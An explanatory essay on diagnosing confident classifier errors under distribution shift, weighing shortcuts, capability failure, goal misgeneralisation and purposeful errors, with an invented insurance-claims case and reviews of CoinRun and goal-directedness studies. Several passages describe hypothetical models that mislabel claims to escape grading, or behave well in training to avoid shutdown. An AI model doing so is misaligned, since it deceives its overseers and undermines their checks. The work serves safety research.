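# Confident classifier errors on unfamiliar inputs: telling a systematic generalisation failure from an emerging goal

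## The rival explanations of a confident error

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. An image network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant is a classifier, and so is a language model asked for a verdict on a document. Most classifiers give each label a probability and return the most probable one. That label's probability is the classifier's confidence. A network that labels a lesion malignant with confidence 0.98 gives benign a probability of 0.02. The same computation produces both the label and the confidence, so the confidence is not necessarily low when the label is wrong.

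Developers build a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its answers match examples with known labels. Those examples come from particular hospitals, years or paper forms, and the inputs the classifier receives in use may differ from them systematically, which is known as distribution shift. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes distribution shift as very widely documented and robustness to it as an unsolved problem. If the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy, staff can pass the doubtful cases to a human, but a confident error doesn't warn them that a case needs checking.

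The usual cause of a confident error is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in training but not in deployment. The standard example is a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion. Clinicians presumably measure the lesions that worry them, so a network can score well in training by detecting the ruler.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains in general terms why training lets this happen. The developers want some function f* from a set of inputs X to a set of labels Y. They search a family of functions f_θ, one for each setting θ of the network's parameters, and keep one that scores well on the training data. The problem can arise when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well in training but disagree on later inputs. The training score gives no reason to prefer either, so which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in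 tendency to settle on some solutions before others) and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

If a classifier errs because it learned a shortcut, its wrong answers serve no purpose. But a system that gives wrong answers because of their effects could make the same errors.

### An insurer's 212 disagreements

In an invented case, an insurer uses a language model to label each incoming claim genuine or fraudulent. When the model labels a claim fraudulent, a human reviews the claim and grades the model's work on it. Nobody grades the claims it labels genuine. The insurer then introduces a new claim form. Staff check 1,000 claims on the new form by hand and find 400 fraudulent and 600 genuine. The model disagrees with the staff on 212 of the 1,000 claims, often with high confidence.

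An error rate of 21.2% is bad, but it is better than guessing. The model disagrees with the staff on 212 claims, whereas a coin toss would disagree on about 500 and a rule that called every claim genuine would disagree on exactly 400. The model therefore still tracks fraud to some extent. It is not yet clear why it disagrees on those 212 claims, and there are four competing explanations.

The most mundane explanation is that the model's skills fail on the new form. Perhaps the scanning software now runs two columns together, so the model receives garbled sentences. It can't read these inputs properly, and its labels on them bear little relation to fraud or to anything else. This is capability misgeneralisation, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define as acting incompetently outside the training distribution.

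A model that relies on a shortcut can make errors on new inputs even though its skills are intact. Suppose that fraudulent claimants tended to leave the optional witness box on the old form empty, and that the model came to rely on this. The new form has no witness box, so every claim now resembles past fraudulent claims in that respect. The model still uses the same shortcut, and therefore labels honest claimants "fraudulent".

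In goal misgeneralisation, the model's skills still work but serve a task other than the intended one. Suppose the model's labels on the new form almost always match whether a reviewer would find a claim suspicious, rather than whether it is fraudulent. On the old form, those two questions may have had the same answers. A behavioural goal is a task that a system's outputs solve well, whether or not the system represents or wants anything.

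This kind of substitution has some theory behind it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses a question-answering system whose developers can check only some of its answers. In the paper's example, the developers of a weather reporter have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so their feedback can never depend directly on whether the sun shone. An honest system that reports its best estimate of the weather fits this feedback no better than one that gives the answer an evaluator would judge true. The paper proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can produce the honest system with certainty, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Fraud is like sunshine in this example, because a reviewer judges it from paperwork and the grade records that judgement.

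The remaining explanation is a purposeful error, in which the model gives the wrong label because of the label's effects. Here a "fraudulent" label has two known effects, a review and a grade. A model that passed doubtful claims as genuine so that nobody would grade it on them would be making purposeful errors. If the grade were removed and the claim left unchanged, this model would change its label, whereas a model relying on an empty witness box would not. The idea rests on what Ngo and colleagues call planning towards internally represented goals, in which a system consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. They leave open how far existing networks without an explicit planning component do this.

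These explanations overlap. "Detect the empty box" is also a task, and a model that relies on the box may perform it very well, so the same error can count as both a shortcut and goal misgeneralisation. A purposeful error is compatible with a behavioural goal but requires much more. Much of the difficulty in the literature comes from failing to distinguish the two.

### Two definitions and a coin

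The term goal misgeneralisation comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent, the system being trained, acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has learned to earn a reward R, which they call the intended objective, and then enters a changed environment. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now achieves low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′, which they call the behavioural objective. They make "appears to optimise" precise by comparing how well a goal-seeking process and an aimless device would each account for the agent's movements.

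Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few, but in training the coin always sits at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, while jumping and dodging as well as before.

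Getting the coin and going right earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent seemed to have learned to go right. But it might instead have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and it took further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". Finding one behavioural goal that fits the record therefore does not rule out others.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalisation, and more randomisation helped further. They counted levels where the agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of capability, separately from levels where it reached the end without the coin. To get a baseline for complete indifference to the coin, they worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible one by accident. Agents trained without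 random placement missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so it may still have influenced them a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their original agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. When they scattered the training coins over only the last fifth of the level, the agents went after coins anywhere.

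Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, including classifiers. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could teach it the task from scratch. Tuning includes writing a better prompt or training the model a little further. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well in that setting, without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other task and not with the intended one.

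The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Langosco and colleagues introduce their topic with an agent that might not recognise the coin in a new position and so navigates competently to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation by their definition. By the definition of Shah and colleagues, it is a capability failure if a little tuning would not restore the recognition, because the agent is then no longer capable of the intended task. The classification therefore depends on what counts as tuning the agent "quickly", and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

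Both definitions also assume that the feedback in training was correct. If the insurer's old labels were wrong, a model that reproduces the mistakes has learned what its developers taught it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, make the same distinction between a goal that developers misspecified and a system that took the wrong general lesson from its training data. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. InstructGPT, an early language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues thought this might be goal misgeneralisation, in which the model had learned the goal "be informative". They also noted that its raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

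### Why classifiers are the hard case

In a game, an observer can often tell an agent's skill from its aim. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training the agent often shared its world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle, collecting repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Anyone watching the two recordings can see that the agent lost its skills when its view was flipped, but still had them when it followed the wrong bot.

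A classifier outputs only a label, so there is no recording of its behaviour to watch. Langosco and colleagues say that goals and capabilities are difficult to separate in supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function. A classifier learns one mapping from input to label, with no obvious division between its capability and its goal. Langosco and colleagues point to the dispute over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers have disagreed on whether the resulting mistakes are defects in the network or correct uses of real but fragile patterns in the data.

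Shah and colleagues apply their lens to image classifiers anyway. In an appendix they go through four cases from earlier research and read each shortcut as a misgeneralised goal:

| Classifier | Intended goal | What the classifier picked up | Misgeneralised goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Detect tumours | It was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler | Detect rulers |
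| Chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | It was more likely to predict pneumonia for hospitals whose patients were in worse health | Detect hospital |
| Wolves and huskies | Detect wolves | It answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, because every training picture of a wolf had snow in it | Detect snow |
| Faces | Detect criminals | Critics suggested that the "non-criminals" in the data were smiling | Detect smiles |

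The researchers deliberately chose wolf pictures with snow in them to plant the shortcut. Shah and colleagues include the face classifier but explicitly refuse to endorse that kind of research.

The wolf classifier fits at least half of the definition, since its answers followed the snow regardless of other features and so it performed the task "detect snow" well. The lesion classifier is a looser match. It was more likely to label a lesion "malignant" when a ruler was present, but that doesn't show it would do well as a ruler detector. The definition also has a clause about the intended task. For all four classifiers, Shah and colleagues give the surviving capability as "image feature detection", which falls short of an ability to detect tumours that a little tuning would bring out. They write in the appendix only that the cases "can be viewed" this way, and the comparison is probably best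 taken as an analogy.

Even where the reading fits, the word "goal" can mislead, because the definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue one. A network with the behavioural goal "detect rulers" would call the lesion malignant whether the label led to surgery, a second opinion or nothing. Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that the examples up to then conclusively showed only behavioural goal misgeneralisation, because observers could see what a system did but could not establish what goal, if any, it had learned. She also used the ruler classifier to argue that a system that competently predicts malignancy from rulers will be incompetent at predicting it from anything else, so in real settings the wrong goal and the failed capability tend to occur together.

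Researchers disagree about how to classify shortcut learning. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, list it among the failures that can be viewed as capability failures, while Shah and colleagues take the opposite view in their appendix. Either classification can be right, depending on which skill is meant. The lesion classifier lacks the skill of diagnosing tumours in the new images, but it can still pick out visual features and applies that skill to the wrong one.

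The clause about capability matters more for a language model, because a language model can do much besides emit one label. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that answers multiple-choice questions under one heading and refuses the same questions under another, although it is still able to answer them. Shah and colleagues found a more natural case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten worked dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for the value of each unknown. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8, so it could plainly do the sum. Its behaviour was consistent with the task of asking at least one question before answering, which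 no example in the prompt had ruled out.

The insurer's model is of this kind. Staff can use better prompts or a small amount of extra training to investigate whether it could have labelled the 212 claims correctly. The answer distinguishes broken skills from the other explanations, but it can't tell a shortcut from a purposeful error, because either might coexist with a good ability to recognise fraud.

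### How good the evidence is

In the most recent review of the evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies bearing on eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. For goal misgeneralisation they assessed only one study, Betley and colleagues (2025), and marked it "proceed with caution" on all three of their measures of validity: whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They called the property poorly defined, said its definition appears to combine several distinct failure modes, and warned that the behaviour might be random or inconsistent rather than directed at anything. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate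 of probability.

The complaint about the definition is fair, as the ruler classifier shows. Uuk and colleagues add to the problem by describing the specification as changing at deployment, whereas in the original account the specification stays the same and the learned goal departs from it. Their finding of "one study" deserves less weight, because they chose studies by influence and explicit relevance to loss of control, stopped searching in August 2025, and covered only models from mid-2025 or earlier. The evidence they graded for this property does not include the coin and sphere experiments.

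Newer work bears on the worry about randomness, at least for simple agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had one such goal and others had two in succession, and the main analysis covers 108 agents. Each agent then entered new mazes, each containing two objects, drawn from 276 possible pairs, some with colours and shapes that had never been a training goal. Training had not prepared the agents to choose between the two objects. If behaviour outside the training distribution were mostly noise, no ranking of the objects would predict the agents' choices.

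A ranking of the objects did predict the agents' choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players, fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the pairs. Shape generally counted for more than colour. The study used toy mazes, one network architecture, one training algorithm and a single training run per agent, so its result does not transfer directly to a model reading insurance claims. It does weaken the inference from "these errors follow a consistent pattern that nobody trained for" to "these errors have a purpose", because even small networks in mazes show consistent preferences that nobody trained for, and a handful of feature weights largely explain them.

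### What turns on the diagnosis

If the scanning software has garbled the text, the insurer should fix the scanner. If the classifier has learned a shortcut, the insurer needs new training data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the right label, and CoinRun suggests that a modest amount can help a lot. The 2% figure comes from a video game with a practically unlimited supply of levels, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how much claims data is needed. The hard part is knowing which variation was missing. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data as a general remedy, but concede that developers often fail to include the relevant diversity even for something as simple as image classification. In the insurer's case, the new form has already revealed the missing variation, since the 1,000 checked claims are examples on which the old rule fails.

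A purposeful error may survive this repair. More claims on the new form would teach the model which labels the staff regard as correct there, but would not remove whatever made the grade matter to its choice of label. Ngo and colleagues explain why, using a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen after an action and one that scores the result. Better predictions normally help such a system generalise. If the scoring part is biased, they can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Measures that usually improve generalisation may then be ineffective or harmful. Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves exactly as intended throughout training because it predicts that bad behaviour would get it shut down. These arguments concern hypothetical systems, most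 of them far more capable than a claims classifier. The nearest experimental support is modest and again comes from mazes. Brown and Young found that agents still valued features of their first goal after a second round of training towards a different one, although this persistence involved no planning.

The two misdiagnoses also have different consequences. An insurer that suspects a purpose when the only cause is a missing witness box wastes some weeks on tests and then retrains the model. If it instead assumes a shortcut when the labels depend on the grade, it will retrain, run another hand check, and perhaps see far fewer than 212 disagreements. But a hand check is a kind of grading. If the model can tell which claims staff are likely to check, the improvement is weak evidence about the claims that it passes as genuine and nobody looks at again.

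## Whether this classifier could have a goal at all

Tests for a purposeful error take time, and for many classifiers nobody needs to run them. An error can be purposeful only if the label has effects and something has connected the system's answers to those effects. Four questions, taken in order, establish whether that is a live possibility:

1. Do the system's outputs affect anything?
2. Did training reward those effects?
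3. Can the system represent them?
4. Does it keep information from one input to the next, or reason before it answers?

A system cannot aim at something it has no way of influencing. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* for their proposed measure, which is zero for any outcome the system's decisions cannot affect. If a hospital runs a lesion classifier over archived photographs and nobody acts on the results, the classifier's errors cannot be a way of bringing about surgery, and the inquiry can stop there. This test rules out few deployed classifiers, because organisations generally install a classifier in order to act on its labels.

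A label can also have effects that training never rewarded. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) cite a medical case in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because they had been receiving more aggressive care. Doctors who relied on the prediction might treat these patients less aggressively, which would raise their real risk. But a model fit once to old records has had no chance to learn to cause this harm, since nothing in those records depended on the model's predictions.

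Representing an effect means having some internal model of what follows from each answer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) makes this one of three conditions for "functional agency", together with generating actions towards an objective and adapting when the link between actions and outcomes changes. The paper rates a thermostat as having no outcome model, a self-driving car as modelling how steering and braking change its position, and a language model as having only correlations between prompts and responses. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, and the one for language models looks low for a model that reasons in writing, since it can at least write out what will happen after each answer. An image network trained only on lesion photographs has received no information from which it could build a representation of surgery.

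The question about memory and reasoning matters because a system without either cannot work out consequences case by case. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distinguish systems that merely react, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change with their own past activity. They propose that only the third kind can be agents, though they don't claim that adaptivity is enough. Their equations and examples leave it unclear whether a feed-forward image network, which passes each image once through a fixed series of calculations, belongs in the first or second group. It fails the condition either way, because its rule stays the same however many images it processes.

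The answers differ for three common designs:

| Question | Feed-forward image classifier, trained once | Model retrained on data its own outputs have shaped | Language model that reasons before its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its outputs affect anything? | Usually | Yes, including its own future training data | Usually |
| Did training reward the effects? | No, if the examples were fixed in advance | Possibly | Possibly, perhaps through training on other tasks |
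| Can it represent them? | Very unlikely from images alone | Depends on the model | Yes, if its prompt or training text describes them |
| Does it keep state or reason? | No | Its past outputs influence it through retraining | It reasons within each answer |

### Agents and devices

All four questions concern how people built the system and how they use it. A different approach starts from behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can take the physical stance, working from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, or the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting what such an agent would do. For Dennett, an observer may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that this helps to predict its behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness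 in AI Systems*, take the intentional stance to imply that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. An observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain its parabolic path, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network takes a board position and assigns a probability to each possible move, so it has the form of a classifier. It plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would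 be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. The intentional stance can therefore be useful even for a purely reactive system, so a "no" to the question about memory and reasoning is weaker evidence against a goal than a "no" to the question about effects.

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best available action for that goal, with some rate of mistakes. Let τ be the observed record of outputs, given the inputs. Each candidate rule d and each candidate goal u gives τ some probability, and a weighted average over the candidates gives one figure for each stance:

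M_dev(τ) = Σ w_d · P(τ | d), summed over rules

M_agt(τ) = Σ w_u · P(τ | u), summed over goals

If the observer starts with even odds between the two, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = M_agt(τ) / (M_agt(τ) + M_dev(τ))

The weights are the observer's prior beliefs about which rules and goals are plausible. In the most general version, each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its weight, so simpler rules count for more.

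In their demonstration, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The calculation favoured an agent when the triangle went straight to one balloon, and a device when it ran in circles. It also strongly favoured a device when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, which an observer might describe as wanting to avoid walls. That result is less informative than it looks, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the calculation never compared "avoid walls" with "turn at a wall".

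Langosco and colleagues used the same calculation to separate goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, and checked it on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted behaviour instead of trained networks. In the script for goal misgeneralisation, the goal moves to a random square but the system still takes the shortest path to the goal's old square. In the script for capability failure, the system has memorised a single route. It wanders for 50 steps from a random start, and if it crosses the route, it follows it to the end. The middle columns give negative log-likelihoods, so a smaller number means that the account predicted the path better.

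| Scripted behaviour | As agent | As device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralisation) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it meets its memorised route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

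For goal misgeneralisation the two accounts differ by 15.9, so the path is about 8 million (e^15.9) times as probable under the agent account as under the device account, and the probability of an agent is practically 1. For capability failure the gap is 3 in favour of the device account, a ratio of about 20 (e^3), so the probability of an agent should be about 1/21, or 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6, and rounding in the figures 72 and 69 can explain the difference.

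Both accounts predict the wandering path badly, though the device account does slightly better. A low probability of "agent" therefore doesn't mean that anyone has found the rule the system follows. The high probabilities are partly a result of the design, because the candidate goals covered every accessible square, including the old goal position, and the script took the shortest path to it. The experiment shows that the definition sorts clear cases as intended. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

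### Why a single label defeats the comparison

On the grid, the evidence for a goal comes from the length of the path, because one goal predicts a whole series of moves from any starting square, whereas a simple reactive rule has to get every turn right using only what lies directly ahead. A classifier gives only one label per input, so there is no series of moves to provide this kind of evidence.

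The lesion classifier can be described as an agent or as a device. As an agent, it seeks to detect rulers and makes a mistake 5% of the time. As a device, it outputs "malignant" if there is a ruler and "benign" otherwise, and departs from this rule 5% of the time. Both descriptions give the same probability to each label on every photograph. If 950 of 1,000 labels fit, the likelihood is 0.95^950 × 0.05^50 under either description, so the ratio between them is exactly 1, and another million photographs would not change it. An analyst's probability that the agent description is correct would therefore stay at its prior value, whether that was 0.5 or 0.01.

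*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a related objection to the method. If a system can behave in only a few ways, as when it makes a single binary choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, and describing it by a goal cannot make that description shorter. The paper also points out that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its outputs suit an outcome by accident, like a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

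Xu and Rivera propose a measure that is easier to compute. They draw policies (complete rules for acting) either at random or by picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the reward-based procedure is more likely than the random one to produce it. In small generated environments with ten states and four actions, simple features helped tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most informative feature was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent in the same state. Policies rated as goal-directed tended to avoid such actions.

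A one-shot classifier has no such states to move between. If every input-label pair gets its own random reward, each available label is equally likely to be the best one for a given input. The reward-based procedure then produces the same distribution of classifiers as chance, so the comparison again favours neither. Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on the language model Llama-2-7B. From its internal activations, they could distinguish fine-tuning that scored one token (a word or piece of a word) from fine-tuning that scored all of them. They treat these two training methods as analogous to different kinds of reward, but telling them apart falls well short of detecting a goal.

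### Any behaviour maximises something

The ruler example reflects a more general difficulty. For any classifier, an analyst can define a utility function (a score for outcomes) that is 1 for the label the classifier actually gives and 0 for any other. Every classifier maximises its own such function perfectly, even one whose scanner has garbled every form. So if a goal is anything that a system's behaviour maximises, every system has a goal.

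MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid this trivial result. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, lets the analyst score a system against outcomes in the world, leaving out the system's own outputs. The analyst names a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a target, such as whether it gets the cheese. For every level of success the mouse could have, the analyst finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. Each of these behaviours is a prediction of how a cheese-seeker with that level of success would act, assuming nothing else about it. The score is the average log-probability that the best of these predictions gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the log-probability under a uniform guess.

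In their example the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns 80% to that move, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin-toss prediction averages ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always went the other way would get the same score, because the measure reflects only how far success or failure at the task looks non-accidental.

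Suppose the analyst applies the measure to the insurer's model with "a review happens" as the target. There are then effectively three utility functions to consider: the model favours reviews, disfavours them or is indifferent. None of them predicts which claims the model will flag. A model that labelled four claims in ten "fraudulent" would score only about 0.02, because the best available prediction is a 60% chance of "genuine" for every claim. This low score suggests the model has no blanket aversion to reviews. But a model so broken that it called every claim genuine would score the full 0.69 for avoiding them. If the analyst adds the contents of the claim to the target, a utility function can favour reviews for some claims and not others, so some function will fit any consistent labelling and the result is trivial again.

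MacDermott and colleagues are clear that the choice of target matters this much. They recommend reading the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, since a system may be aiming at something the analyst did not think to measure. Their experiments were small and used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the environment, so a list of 212 past errors is not enough. The score describes behaviour on the inputs at hand and may change on new ones, which is a problem when the errors come from a distribution shift. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that happen to fit a particular set of inputs, but they leave this to future work.

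### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm sets a price to maximise profit and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe can reduce the flow of water as effectively as a valve, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

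Their main example is a mouse between two squares on icy ground. The mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips into the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that has been able to learn this, for instance over repeated trials, will switch sides. The switch is evidence that it went right because of the cheese. This test avoids the trivial-utility problem, because the function "do whatever I in fact do" gives no reason to switch. It also works for a single binary choice, where the comparison of agents and devices fails.

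The condition that the system must be able to find out about the change makes it harder to count a classifier as an agent. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy no longer adapts to new consequences, so the agent is the training process that produced it.

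A frozen image classifier is in the same position as the thermostat. A language model may not be, even with its weights frozen, because someone can tell it that the consequences have changed. Kenton and colleagues mention that natural language makes such changes easy to communicate to humans, and a prompt can communicate them to a language model in the same way. An experimenter can then observe whether the model's labels change.

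MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that the analyst must decide by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. Counting the training process as part of the system can also change the answer from "no" to "yes", as the thermostat example shows, so it helps to state whether a diagnosis is about the deployed network alone or the network plus whoever retrains it.

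### Predictors that steer their own inputs

The boundary matters most when a model's outputs shape the data it will later learn from. Krueger and colleagues call a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its readers like, or because its choices drive away the readers who are hard to predict. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two.

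They distinguish three conditions. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so. Most supervised learning keeps such incentives hidden, because each update compares a prediction with the right answer and takes no account of the prediction's later effects.

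Krueger and colleagues built a very small prediction problem to see what would reveal such an incentive. At each step, a predictor guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Such a guess raises the predictor's expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but makes it more accurate later. A predictor fails the test to the extent that it accepts the immediate error for the later accuracy.

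Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses a little after each error, almost never made the trade. They often did when the researchers added population-based training with large populations. This method trains many predictors side by side, and at intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth and randomly adjusts their learning settings. The researchers still measured performance by squared error, but a predictor whose guess has strayed above 0.5 may face an easier number by the time of the comparison, so it scores well and the method copies it. More frequent comparisons also made the trade more common.

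A longer time horizon is only part of the explanation, since failures occurred even when the comparison took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues think selection also exploited a correlation, because a predictor that makes the guess that worsens its immediate performance probably made the same guess a moment ago and is already benefiting from it. In a companion test based on the prisoner's dilemma, an agent played against its own previous move and was supposed to maximise only its immediate reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to sacrifice immediate reward in three of five runs, even without a population. Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next, reduced failures in both tests to near the baseline, with some exceptions.

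They then simulated a news recommender, which was a small classifier. Readers' interests and loyalty changed in response to the articles it put at the top. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and also made its readership and their interests shift faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Rotation did not work well in this simulation.

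Krueger and colleagues emphasise that the simulated readers are built to change, so some shift would occur whatever the training method. The finding is that selection can increase that shift. They designed the small tests so that a learner could easily find the incentive. The experiments don't measure how often deployed classifiers encounter such an incentive, or how often they pursue it.

The experiments show that an effect can shape a predictor that doesn't represent it. The predictor in the small test has no inputs and consists of two adjustable numbers, so it cannot represent the next step or anything else. Yet the population method selected a value above 0.5 for one of those numbers because of what a high guess brings about. The guess would adapt to different consequences only if somebody ran the training again, so in Kenton and colleagues' terms the agent, if there is one, is the whole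 training process. Finding that a classifier doesn't represent the effects of its outputs therefore rules out planning by the classifier itself, but not errors that selection has favoured for their effects.

### The claims model

The insurer's model passes the question about effects, since a "fraudulent" label triggers a graded review.

Whether training rewarded those effects depends on how the insurer obtained the model. If developers trained it once on old claims with settled outcomes, the grades played no part. But suppose the insurer tries two versions on the 1,000 checked claims and keeps the one with the better grades. Version A flags 412 claims, and reviewers agree with it on 300. Version B flags only the 200 most blatant, and reviewers agree on 194. Each version disagrees with the staff on 212 claims. A raises 112 false alarms and misses 100 frauds, while B raises 6 false alarms and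 misses 206. Because nobody grades the claims they pass as genuine, A has 73% of its graded labels upheld and B has 97%. The insurer therefore keeps B, which misses more than twice as many frauds, and this can happen even if neither version represents the grades.

A language model could have a notion of being reviewed, since its training text probably contains a good deal about audits, reviews and fraud investigations. Its knowledge of this particular review depends mainly on what the insurer has told it. If the prompt explains that a human will check and score every claim it flags, the model has the information it would need to make an error on purpose. If neither the prompt nor the training data mentions the review, the model could only guess. Even if its training on claims did not reward human approval, a tendency to seek good grades might carry over from other tasks, where developers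 often train language models on human approval.

If the model handles each claim in a fresh session, it cannot count the claims it has flagged or adjust later labels to earlier grades. It can still reason about the grade if the insurer lets it write out its reasoning before the verdict. A version that must give the label immediately can do much less of this reasoning, though AlphaGo's policy network shows that training can make the output of a single pass look quite purposeful.

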